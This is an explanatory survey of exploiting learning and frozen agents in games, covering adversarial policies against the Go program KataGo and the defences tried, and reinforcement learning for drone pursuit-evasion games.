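Deng and colleagues prove that an exploiter can't average significantly more than the Stackelberg value against an opponent with low swap regret. Low external regret guarantees the same limit if the opponent has only two actions. With three or more, some games let the exploiter beat multiplicative weights and similar learning rules by a margin over the Stackelberg value that grows linearly with the number of rounds. Policy regret is designed to account for how the exploiter would have reacted if the opponent had played differently, which neither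 swap regret nor external regret does.

An exploiter can steer an opponent that learns very slowly, even with only two actions. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) gives an example in which the exploiter can either train or harvest. Training gives the exploiter nothing but rewards the opponent for choosing its second action. Harvesting gives the exploiter 1 whenever the opponent chooses that action and gives the opponent nothing. Over a period of length 1,000 with $\eta=0.004$, the best constant policy earns 500, while training until time 198 and then harvesting earns 552.

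If $\eta$ is proportional to $1/T$, this advantage over constant policies grows linearly with $T$. The result doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues' theorem, because a learner taking steps that small adapts too slowly to keep its regret low. The exploiter also earns far less than the Stackelberg value, which is 1 per round in this game.

Planning is also much harder outside zero-sum games. Overman studied games in which the sum of the two players' payoff tables has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. Efficient algorithms can find an equilibrium in these games. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the exploiter's best total to within 0.1, even if the exploiter can use only constant policies.

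## Training an attacker against a frozen agent

An exploiter facing a learning opponent has to predict how that opponent will change. A frozen agent, meaning one that has finished training, is an easier target because its policy stays the same however often someone plays against it. Anyone with a copy can train a second agent, the attacker, only to beat it. Researchers call the attacker's policy an adversarial policy and the frozen agent its victim.

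The victim's policy $y$ is fixed, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, even if the victim randomises or searches many moves ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore test how exploitable the victim is in games far too large to solve.

### What a successful attack proves

Training finds some attacker $\hat x$, which may not be the best one. The victim's exploitability therefore has two parts:

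$$e(y)=\big[V^{\hat x,y}-V^*\big]+\big[\max_x V^{x,y}-V^{\hat x,y}\big].$$

The first bracket is the attacker's measured result minus the value of the game. The second is how far the attacker falls short of a best response. This shortfall is unknown but never negative, so the first bracket is only a lower bound on exploitability. In Go, if each player takes each colour half the time, neither has an advantage, so the value is a 50% chance of winning. If an attacker wins 97% of its games, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

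An attacker's loss is very weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit, because the second bracketed term may be large. For example, the pursuer at the fork who guards left 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.142, but an attacking evader that got stuck on running left would be caught 70% of the time and would reveal no weakness.

Some methods look for an agent's weaknesses without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for game situations in which an agent plays badly. This is faster, but an opponent may not be able to bring those situations about, whereas a trained attacker has to reach its winning positions by legal play.

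### Simulated robots

Gleave and others drew attention to adversarial policies in 2020. Their victims were simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play to compete in contests such as running past a blocker. The attackers won without getting good at these contests. One blocker fell over and lay on the ground, and the runner lost its balance, even though it could get past upright blockers. When Gleave and others hid the blocker's position from the runner, it did much better against this attacker.

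Go programs provided a harder test than these robots. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the robots were below human ability, so they may have been vulnerable just because they weren't very good. A small change in a robot's movements can also make it fall.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A tree search then explores the promising moves. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

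Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the strongest KataGo network of 2022. They could run the network on any position but didn't use its weights. Their attacker had the same general design as KataGo, with three changes to the training:

1. The attacker played against the frozen KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
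2. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This gave it a very good opponent model, although the model left out KataGo's own search. Including that search would have multiplied the cost by the number of visits KataGo used.
3. Training began against an old, weak version of KataGo without search. Each time the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more. A beginner that started against the full program would have lost every game and learned little from the results.

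The first attacker won by leaving hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and getting KataGo to pass before capturing them. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules KataGo used gave it no points for an area that still contained enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

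They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a much deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it usually plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

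| KataGo's visits per move | Test games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, all above one half.

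Human amateurs beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a non-transitive cycle, like rock-paper-scissors. Training the attacker took 10% to 14% as much compute as training KataGo, depending on the estimate.

Timbers and others had independently developed a similar method, called approximate best response. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, when the copy played without search, and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

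### Other programs and human attackers

The cyclic attack also works on programs that the attacker never trained against. The attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies. It also loses to amateurs, so it should never beat such programs.

People can do much better because they can adapt the idea. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that would practically guarantee a human professional the win. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The attacker had therefore found a general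 strategy that people could understand, not just one lucky sequence of moves.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won 119 of 2,050 games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 when KataGo searched a little. Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against the new network, which brought its win rate back to 47% at 4,096 visits.

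Tseng and colleagues tested later networks with over twice as much of this training. They report in their introduction that the original attacker won 0% of games against the defended program and that retraining raised its win rate to 92%. Their detailed results for the strongest network, from May 2024, show lower win rates of 75% at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The 92% figure probably refers to games with less search.

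Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings, called the "gift attack". KataGo gives away two stones in a shape where it can normally take one back immediately, but the attacker arranges the position so that taking it back would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, a KataGo developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. The network apparently never learned the one shape where the rule decides the game, because the rule almost never matters otherwise.

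For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained the victim with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest in self-play. They then froze the victim and trained the attacker against it. With enough search, each victim learned to beat the attackers from all previous rounds. The attackers kept finding new versions of the cyclic attack, with different sizes and shapes for the ring and the group inside it.

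After the final round, the ninth attacker still won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never met the intermediate victims, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the final victim. The new attacker won 81% of games against that victim at 512 visits.

The third defence used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. All the vulnerable programs were thought to use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and a ring can stretch across the whole board. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with one. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512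 visits. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Final victim of the arms race | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Final victim of the arms race | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
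| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure makes the attack look worse than it is, because it includes the original attacker's training and because the vision transformer had little training. The retraining alone took about 410 days on one graphics processor, while training the victim took 563.

### Reading the win rates

By the formula above, a win rate of 42% does not show that the victim is exploitable, since a copy of the victim would win half its games. At 4,096 visits, the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final victim, but the 2022 network won 66% against it. So the arms race had also made the victim weaker at ordinary Go, by about 115 Elo points relative to the 2022 network. A defence that weakens KataGo this much is hard to recommend to people who use it to study the game.

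The 42% still matters because the attacker plays so badly otherwise. Tseng and colleagues therefore added other measures. One is whether a human of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, would have avoided the losing mistake. All the defended programs fail this test, because an amateur can defeat the cyclic attacks by capturing the inner group in time. Another is how much computing the attack needs. Repeating the victim's whole training would produce an opponent that wins half the time, so an attack reveals a special weakness only if it needs much less computing than that.

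The arms race also shows that a failed attack doesn't prove a victim is safe. The victims from rounds five, six and eight did fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of them even when the victims used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those victims were no safer than the others, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

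### Why self-play missed the weakness

Self-play gives a network plenty of practice in the positions that two copies of it tend to reach. Rings are rare in those games, so they cause the same problem as the unexplored states in Anderson and colleagues' war game. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that the network applies rules of thumb from ordinary groups to rings, where they fail. A group is safe if it encloses two eyes, which are separate empty points that the opponent can't fill. One rule of thumb is that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, but in a ring such an eye can be real. Wu notes that people usually understand this exception after a few examples, while the network needs examples of every variation.

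There are a great many variations, which differ in the size of the ring, the kind of eye it has, whether the inner group is alive, and how many empty points each group has left, among other factors listed by the developer commenting on *Beyond the Board*. An attacker stops searching once it finds one combination that works, so training against it corrects the victim's play against that combination but not against most of the others. This is consistent with the arms race, in which each victim beat the old attackers and lost to new ones.

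The attacks also cast doubt on the earlier evidence from human chess records that cycles are rare among the strongest strategies. Strong players don't try strategies that lose to amateurs, so these records couldn't reveal a weakness like KataGo's.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a digital card game, found a similar gap between strength and safety. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when a learner trained to beat each of them. The study trained the attacker only once per defence, so some of the difference may be luck in that training.

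Training against many opponents, as in PSRO or AlphaStar's league, might help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a fighting game. Policies from a league or PSRO were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a trained exploiter still won more than half its games against each of them. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently by staying defensive and using well-timed low kicks. Nobody has yet trained a Go program of KataGo's strength with these methods, so it is unclear whether such training would find the cyclic attack on its own.

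### How much the defences helped

The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it searched a lot, but not when it searched little. Against the undefended 2022 network, the attacker quickly learned to win even at high search. In the arms race, the new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help. At 256 visits, however, its win rate passed 60% after about 500 processor-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit KataGo.

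More search helped against every attack, though by very different amounts. The mistake in the gift attack is only two or three moves deep, so search finds it fairly easily. A cyclic attack takes much longer to play out, and the network may rate the saving move so low that the search hardly explores it.

It is unreasonable to expect a Go program to have no weaknesses, because Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions and no known method can compute an equilibrium or a policy's exact exploitability in a game that large. Some winning attack on KataGo almost certainly exists whatever its developers do, so they can only hope to make it impractical to find.

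Tseng and colleagues think this may be possible, since defending against any one known attack takes little computing. Finding new attacks was the slow part of the arms race, and took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. A faster way of finding varied attacks would allow many more rounds. They also suggest updating the victim while attackers are still searching for a weakness, so that the attackers no longer have the fixed target that makes this kind of training work so well.

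### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a newly trained attack on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The best evidence is an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, in which Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. But Wu calls the underlying problem "still unsolved" and expects some large or unusual rings to fool the network. A new attacker would probably find such a ring, since earlier networks also resisted the known attacks but lost to newly trained attackers.

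Newer network designs may reduce the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from the original cyclic attacker, it cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. It also played better than a purely convolutional network of the same depth. However, recorded games test only the old attack, and training on hand-made positions had already reduced that attack's success rate to almost nothing without stopping new attacks.

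KataGo switched to transformers for its strongest networks in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer mistakes in complicated fights but doesn't mention cyclic attacks. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was still vulnerable to these attacks, so we shouldn't assume that the new design is safe.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage and apparently didn't use a cyclic attack. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo while giving it nine stones.

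## Pursuit and evasion

A chase between two drones is an example of what researchers call a pursuit-evasion game. Unlike Go players, who take turns and see the whole board, the drones move at the same time and may lose sight of each other. Their goals may also not be exactly opposed, as they are in Go, because both drones want to avoid a crash. The mathematical theory of pursuit-evasion games is older than most of reinforcement learning, but it gives exact answers only for fairly simple chases.

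### Capture time as the payoff

Rufus Isaacs founded the theory of differential games in the 1950s and 1960s. In these games the state changes continuously, at a rate $\dot s=f(s,u,v)$ that depends on the pursuer's control $u$ and the evader's control $v$. The payoff is often the time until capture, which the pursuer tries to minimize and the evader tries to maximize. The value function $V(s)$ is the capture time from state $s$ when both play optimally.

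Over a very short time $\Delta$, the equation that Shapley used for games with separate moves becomes

$$V(s)=\min_u\max_v\big[\Delta+V(s+f(s,u,v)\,\Delta)\big].$$

Subtracting $V(s)$ from both sides, dividing by $\Delta$ and letting $\Delta$ shrink to zero gives

$$0=\min_u\max_v\big[1+\nabla V(s)\cdot f(s,u,v)\big],\qquad V=0\text{ at capture}.$$

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. *Fast and the Furious* (Smithline, 2025) describes it as one of the most important results in the field. When both players play optimally, each second of the chase reduces the remaining capture time by one second.

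For example, suppose a pursuer with a speed of 2 starts 10 units behind an evader with a speed of 1, on open ground. The evader does best to run directly away, and the pursuer does best to head straight for it. The distance $d$ then shrinks by 1 per time unit, so the chase lasts 10 time units. $V=d$ satisfies the equation because $1+(1-2)=0$. Neither side needs to randomise, because its best direction stays the same even if the other knows it, whereas at the fork the best branch depended on the opponent's choice.

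A pursuer that always heads straight for the evader catches it within 10 time units, whichever way the evader runs. If the evader runs in a straight line at right angles to the initial line between them, capture takes 6.7 time units. A pursuer that correctly predicts this path can head directly for the meeting point and catch the evader in 5.8, but if it commits to that point, the evader can turn and avoid being caught there.

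An evader as fast as its pursuer can stay ahead forever on open ground. A chase between identical drones is therefore a contest only if walls confine it, and walls make the equation much harder to solve. A drone's state also has 12 numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. A table for two drones with ten possible values per number would need $10^{24}$ entries. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this rapid growth in size as a reason to use reinforcement learning instead.

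### A ring of four nodes

A city map can be simplified to a graph, in which agents move between nodes along edges. One example is a ring of four nodes, numbered 1 to 4. In each round the pursuers move before the evader, and each agent may move to a neighbouring node or stay put. A pursuer catches the evader by moving onto its node.

A single pursuer never catches a careful evader that starts on the opposite node. Whenever the pursuer moves next to it, the evader moves to the node opposite the pursuer's new position. Two pursuers always catch the evader. If both start at node 1 and the evader is at node 3, they move to nodes 2 and 4. The evader now has a pursuer on each side, and one of them catches it in the next round.

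A computer can find these results by working backwards. It assigns the label 0 to every position in which a pursuer has caught the evader, 1 to every position from which the pursuers can force a capture in one round, and so on. The pursuers can't force a capture from a position that never gets a label. With one pursuer, the labelling stops after the positions in which the pursuer is next to the evader and about to move, because a careful evader never has to enter one.

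The result changes slightly if everyone moves at the same time and agents can pass each other on an edge. A lone pursuer still fails, because the evader can always go to the node opposite the pursuer's current position, which the pursuer cannot reach that round. But two pursuers can no longer guarantee a capture by any fixed deadline, because the evader has three possible destinations and they can cover only two. Once the pursuers stand on different nodes, they can catch the evader with probability 2/3 in each round, or after 1.5 rounds on average, by choosing at random which two destinations to cover. An evader that also chooses at random can prevent them from doing better.

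The number of positions is the number of nodes raised to the number of agents, including the evader. A 500-node map has 125 million positions with two pursuers and about $8\times10^{18}$ with six. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, note that deciding whether a team can always catch the evader is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every such game in polynomial time. This holds without any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

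### Hidden positions

The theory so far assumes that everyone knows where everyone else is. In *Strategic Communication under Threat*, La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2025) study a pursuer that has to ask for the evader's position by radio. Asking reveals the pursuer's position, and someone may then shoot it down, with probability $2^{-r/r_e}$, where $r$ is the distance to the evader and $r_e$ is a "shooting radius". At three times this radius, each request carries a risk of 1/8, so the pursuer has a 51% chance of surviving five requests.

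The SHADOW program has separate networks for steering, for deciding when to request the evader's position, and for estimating that position between requests. The estimating network, an opponent model, trains together with the other two so that it keeps up with changes in the evader's behavior. SHADOW pursuers succeeded more often than those trained with six other methods.

### Learning in teams

When several pursuers learn at once, each pursuer's decision problem changes as its teammates learn, even if the evader's policy stays the same. An adversarial team Markov game models this situation. All team members receive the same reward, and a single adversary receives the negative of the team's reward.

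A Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition with a team of pursuers than in a two-player game, because it rules out only gains that one team member could make alone. Suppose an evader hides in a tunnel, and two pursuers can catch it only by entering from both ends. If neither enters, neither gains by going in alone, so this is an equilibrium. Both entering is also an equilibrium, with a much better result for the team, whereas all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value.

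*Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) gave the first learning algorithm guaranteed to find an approximate equilibrium of such a game from a polynomial number of samples. The adversary learns a near-best response to the team's current policies, and the team members then take turns improving the team's result against that response. Each player needs to see only the states and its own rewards.

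The number of samples depends on the sum of the players' action counts, not on their product. Six pursuers with five moves each contribute 30 to this sum, while a table of their joint moves would need 15,625 columns. However, the algorithm may find a poor equilibrium, such as the one in which both pursuers stay outside the tunnel.

### Rewards that are not exactly opposite

Drone researchers often add rewards and penalties that encourage safe flight or speed up learning. These can stop the game from being zero-sum. In March 2026, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone to catch another one in a net. The two drones' rewards have the form

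$$r^P=r^{\text{catch}}-r^{\text{dist}}-c^P,\qquad r^E=-r^{\text{catch}}+r^{\text{dist}}-c^E.$$

The pursuer gains 10 for a catch and the evader loses 10. The small distance term rewards the pursuer for getting close and the evader for staying away. These terms cancel when we add the two rewards, which leaves $-(c^P+c^E)$, where $c^P$ and $c^E$ are penalties for collisions, crashes, leaving the arena and sharp rotation commands.

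A drone that crashes or leaves the arena loses 30 points, and its opponent gains nothing. Suppose a dive would raise the pursuer's chance of a catch by 20 percentage points and its chance of a crash by 10. On average, the pursuer would gain 2 points from the extra catches but lose 3 from the extra crashes, so it should not dive. The evader can exploit this by flying close to the walls, where chasing it is dangerous. Gavin and colleagues therefore added a penalty zone along the walls that applies only to the evader.

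In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) also use rewards that aren't exact opposites. To discourage violent collisions, they give the pursuer a smaller bonus when it intercepts the evader at high speed. For a capture at a closing speed of 2.5 metres per second, the pursuer gains about 0.5 points, but the evader still loses 10.

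As in the version of the fork game with crashes, an equilibrium policy then no longer guarantees its usual payoff.

### The pursuer that couldn't catch a hovering drone

Gavin and colleagues trained both drones at the same time. During training, each drone had a centralised critic that also received the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and current action, but the critic's targets still moved.

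The pursuer first learned to catch an evader that could barely fly. The evader then learned to dodge, and the pursuer's rewards collapsed until it found another way to catch the evader. This cycle repeated several times before the reward curves levelled off. Gavin and colleagues suggest that the pair was approaching a Nash equilibrium.

Their own tests don't support this. They ran 10,000 simulated episodes for each pairing of three pursuers with three evaders. Two of the pursuers followed standard guidance rules. One flew straight at the evader, and the other used proportional navigation, which also accounts for the evader's motion. The table shows catch rates in an arena 40 metres wide.

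| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Evader that flies away from the pursuer and walls | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at the evader | 100% | 16% | 25% |
| Proportional navigation | 98% | 69% | 49% |
| Learned | 21% | 34% | 67% |

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium pursuer does at least as well against any other evader as it does against an equilibrium evader. The learned pursuer did much worse against both hand-written evaders than against the learned evader it trained with. It crashed in 42% of episodes against the evader that flies away, compared with 17% against the learned evader, so safer flying doesn't explain the worse results.

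Gavin and colleagues suggest this happened because the pursuer had probably never encountered a stationary evader in training and always acted as if the evader would flee. A separately trained pursuer caught the hovering drone 91% of the time in an arena 8 metres wide, where the walls restricted the evader more.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known example of learners that keep forcing each other to adapt. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of simulated hiders and seekers in a world with movable boxes and ramps, and identified six phases of strategy.

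At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then began locking the ramps in place before building their shelters. The seekers found that they could ride on a box to reach a shelter, so the hiders learned to lock the boxes too. Nobody had programmed these strategies or rewarded the agents for using tools.

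Most of the new strategies build on earlier ones and use objects in new ways, so the sequence looks like steady progress. The agents may still have forgotten earlier skills, as can happen in other self-play. Baker and colleagues recognised that progress is hard to evaluate from competition alone, and proposed testing what the agents had learned by retraining them on separate tasks.

Tang and colleagues measured forgetting directly in simulated drones. The pursuer scores by keeping the evader within its 60-degree field of view and a range of 3 metres. In two training runs, they saved the evader after 10,000 updates and tested later pursuers against this fixed copy.

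| Pursuer's training | Saved evader in view, first run | Saved evader in view, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 updates | 73% | 71% |
| 20,000 updates | 55% | 46% |
| About 30,000 updates | 54% | 43% |

Against the latest evader, the final pursuers scored 91% and 79%, up from 16% at the start of training. During the same training, they lost much of their skill against an opponent they had already learned to follow.

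### Alternating training against the latest opponent

*Learning Multi-Pursuit Evasion for Safe Targeted Navigation of Drones* (Xiao and Feroskhan, 2023) introduced AMS-DRL, a method that freezes one side while the other learns. An evader first learns to fly to a target with no pursuers present. A team of pursuers then learns to stop the frozen evader, the evader learns to get past the frozen pursuers, and the two sides continue to alternate. Each stage trains only against the latest version of the opponent.

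Training ends when both sides have nearly the same success rate, which Xiao and Feroskhan treat as a sign of an approximate Nash equilibrium. However, equal success rates don't imply an equilibrium. If a pursuer at the fork guards left 20% of the time and the evader always runs left, each side succeeds half the time. Training would end there, although the pursuer could raise its capture rate to 90% by always guarding left.

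Xiao and Feroskhan also give a proof of the method's convergence that assumes every stage improves the policy being trained. The turn-taking learners at the fork meet this condition too, but they cycle through the same four policies forever.

In simulations against cooperating pursuers, the AMS-DRL evader reached its target more often than evaders using other methods. The comparison doesn't show how well this evader would do against a pursuer trained specifically to beat it.

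### Training against a population

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues replaced the single opponent with a growing population of frozen ones, a design based on PSRO. Over 13 generations, each side trained against a few hand-written controllers and all of the other side's earlier policies.

They tried choosing opponents either uniformly or with AMSPB-P, which gives 70% of the weight to uniform choice and 30% to AlphaStar's rule for favoring hard opponents. In the earlier example with three stored opponents, AMSPB-P would give the easiest one 24% of the training games, compared with 1% under AlphaStar's rule alone.

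For comparison, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues built their own version of AMS-DRL. They trained each method three times, with the same number of steps in each run. They then tested each method's final policies against opponents from the other two methods, which those policies hadn't faced in training. A method's score is the lower of its win rates as pursuer and as evader.

| Method | Standard starting positions | 60 varied starting arrangements |
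|---|---|---|
| AMSPB-P | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Population with uniform choice | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| AMS-DRL | 0.27 | 0.15 |

These scores probably exaggerate the differences. No method plays against itself, so the strongest method faces the two weaker ones, and the weakest faces the two stronger ones. But AMS-DRL also did worse against older opponents and most hand-written ones.

AMSPB-P also had some trouble with hovering evaders. Its program used a single difficulty score for evaders that hovered, circled or flew figures of eight. Once the pursuer could catch the moving ones, the shared score fell and the pursuer got less practice against hovering. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues fixed this by giving hovering its own score.

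### A conflicting result

Tang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents, but got a different ranking. With equal training data for each role, ordinary self-play did better on average than training against past opponents, both as pursuer and as evader.

This result is not clear-cut, because pursuers trained by ordinary self-play did best only against evaders trained the same way. Against the other two groups of evaders, the best pursuers had trained against past opponents, with more practice against those they often failed against. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues excluded each method's own opponents from their scores. Tang and colleagues' comparison also rests on only two training runs per method.

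The evaders trained by ordinary self-play did worse against an unfamiliar opponent. A simple hand-written pursuer kept them in view 12% of the time, compared with 5% to 6% for evaders trained against past opponents. These results suggest that ordinary self-play may be reasonable when training time is short and the real opponent will resemble the training partner, but training against a population seems safer when the opponent is unknown.

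Both studies tested policies against opponents they hadn't trained with, but neither trained new attackers against the final policies, so we don't know how exploitable any of these drones are.

### One policy for many maps

Lu and colleagues avoided the choice between training partners by using opponents that play perfectly. On a graph of moderate size, a program can compute equilibrium policies for both sides by working backwards from the captures. They did this for graphs made from 76 computer-generated maps, then trained one network on all the graphs, always against the equilibrium opponent for the current graph. They call this method equilibrium policy generalization (EPG).

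The network's inputs are the shortest-path distances from every node to every agent, which have the same meaning on any map. Training also encourages the network to copy the equilibrium moves. Without this, it learned slowly, because an untrained pursuer almost never catches a perfect evader and so gets little feedback. Copying alone gave worse results than copying combined with reinforcement learning.

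The backward calculation gives an equilibrium only if optimal play doesn't need randomness. With simultaneous moves, this condition fails when two pursuers on the four-node ring must land on the evader's node to capture it. Lu and colleagues use an easier capture rule, in which a team of two succeeds as soon as one pursuer is next to the evader. Under this rule, the perfect pursuers always succeeded on the test maps.

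Lu and colleagues tested the finished pursuers on ten new maps without retraining them. They also trained a new evader on each map to beat the pursuers. The table shows how often two pursuers succeeded on five of the maps.

| Map | Learned pursuers against perfect evader | Learned pursuers against newly trained evader | Pursuers that take the shortest path, against perfect evader |
|---|---|---|---|
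| Ten-by-ten grid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Times Square | 98% | 95% | 14% |
| Eiffel Tower | 97% | 98% | 81% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 62% | 67% | 2% |
| The Bund, Shanghai | 60% | 56% | 13% |

Averaged over all ten maps, the learned pursuers caught the perfect evader 85% of the time, compared with 27% for pursuers that take the shortest path. This is impressive for maps the network had never seen. But perfect pursuers would have caught it every time, so the learned ones are clearly exploitable on some maps. On the Bund, the newly trained evader escaped in 44% of games, and a better evader might escape more often.

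Lu and colleagues take the new evaders' limited success as a sign that the pursuers are robust. However, these evaders did better than the perfect evader on only two of the ten maps. A true best response always does at least as well as the equilibrium policy, so training didn't produce one on most maps. An exact best response would be a better test, and the graphs are small enough to compute one.

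EPG's main advantage is that it doesn't need new training or a new equilibrium calculation when the map changes. The network needs only new distances, which take about $n^3$ steps to compute for $n$ nodes. With two pursuers, the equilibrium calculation also takes roughly $n^3$ steps, so EPG is only a little faster. With six pursuers, the equilibrium calculation takes roughly $n^7$ steps, so EPG is much faster.

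### Recognising the evader

EPG requires everyone to see all positions. *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* (Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues, 2025) studies pursuit in a simulated city where buildings and trees block the view. One pursuer watches from above while the other flies low and makes the catch. The pursuers don't know where the evader starts, where it is going or how it behaves.

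Kalanther and colleagues started with a simple evader, evader A, and trained a team to catch it. They then trained evader B to escape this team, and a second team to catch evader B. During a chase, a classifier predicts which evader the pursuers are facing and switches to the matching team policy.

| Team policy at the start | Evader | Caught without switching | Caught with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
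| Trained against A | A | 80% | 80% |
| Trained against A | B | 3% | 28% |
| Trained against B | B | 60% | 45% |
| Trained against B | A | 10% | 18% |

The first column of results shows that the training was narrow, since each team did reasonably well against its own evader and very badly against the other. Switching helped when the team started with the wrong policy, but hurt the team that started with the right policy for evader B. The average over the four cases rose only from 38% to 43%. A classifier that always chose correctly from the start would have achieved 70%.

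The classifier was right 98% of the time during training, but took much longer to identify the evader in live chases. Its training data came from chases in which the pursuers kept one policy throughout. In live chases, the pursuers switched policies, which produced sequences of observations the classifier had never seen.

The tests used only evaders A and B, although the title calls the method "evader-agnostic". The results show that the pursuers can sometimes recognise a familiar evader, but not how the pursuers would handle a new one.

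### Tests on real hardware

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew two small drones, weighing about 40 grams each, 42 times. In 19 flights, learned policies controlled both drones, and the pursuer caught the evader in 13 of them. The AMSPB-P pursuer caught its own training partner in all five attempts. Against evaders from the uniform population, it caught the evader in two of five flights and left the arena in two others. There were too few flights to rank the methods.

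A person also steered one of the drones in six flights, three as the evader and three as the pursuer, and lost to the learned policy every time. But the person could give only general velocity commands, while the learned policies controlled thrust and rotation directly.

Tang and colleagues flew one pair of policies ten times, with each policy running on a computer aboard its drone. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64% of the time, the same as in simulation, although the results varied more between real flights than between simulated ones. No flight ended in a crash. Gavin and colleagues flew a real pursuer against a simulated evader, and the pursuer made seven virtual catches in 28 seconds.

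The policies in these three studies flew real drones without retraining after simulation, which shows that learned policies can cope with real motors, delays and air. The flights don't test how well a drone can find its opponent, because external cameras tracked the drones in arenas without obstacles. The policies also didn't learn during the flights, so no drone faced an opponent that was still adapting.

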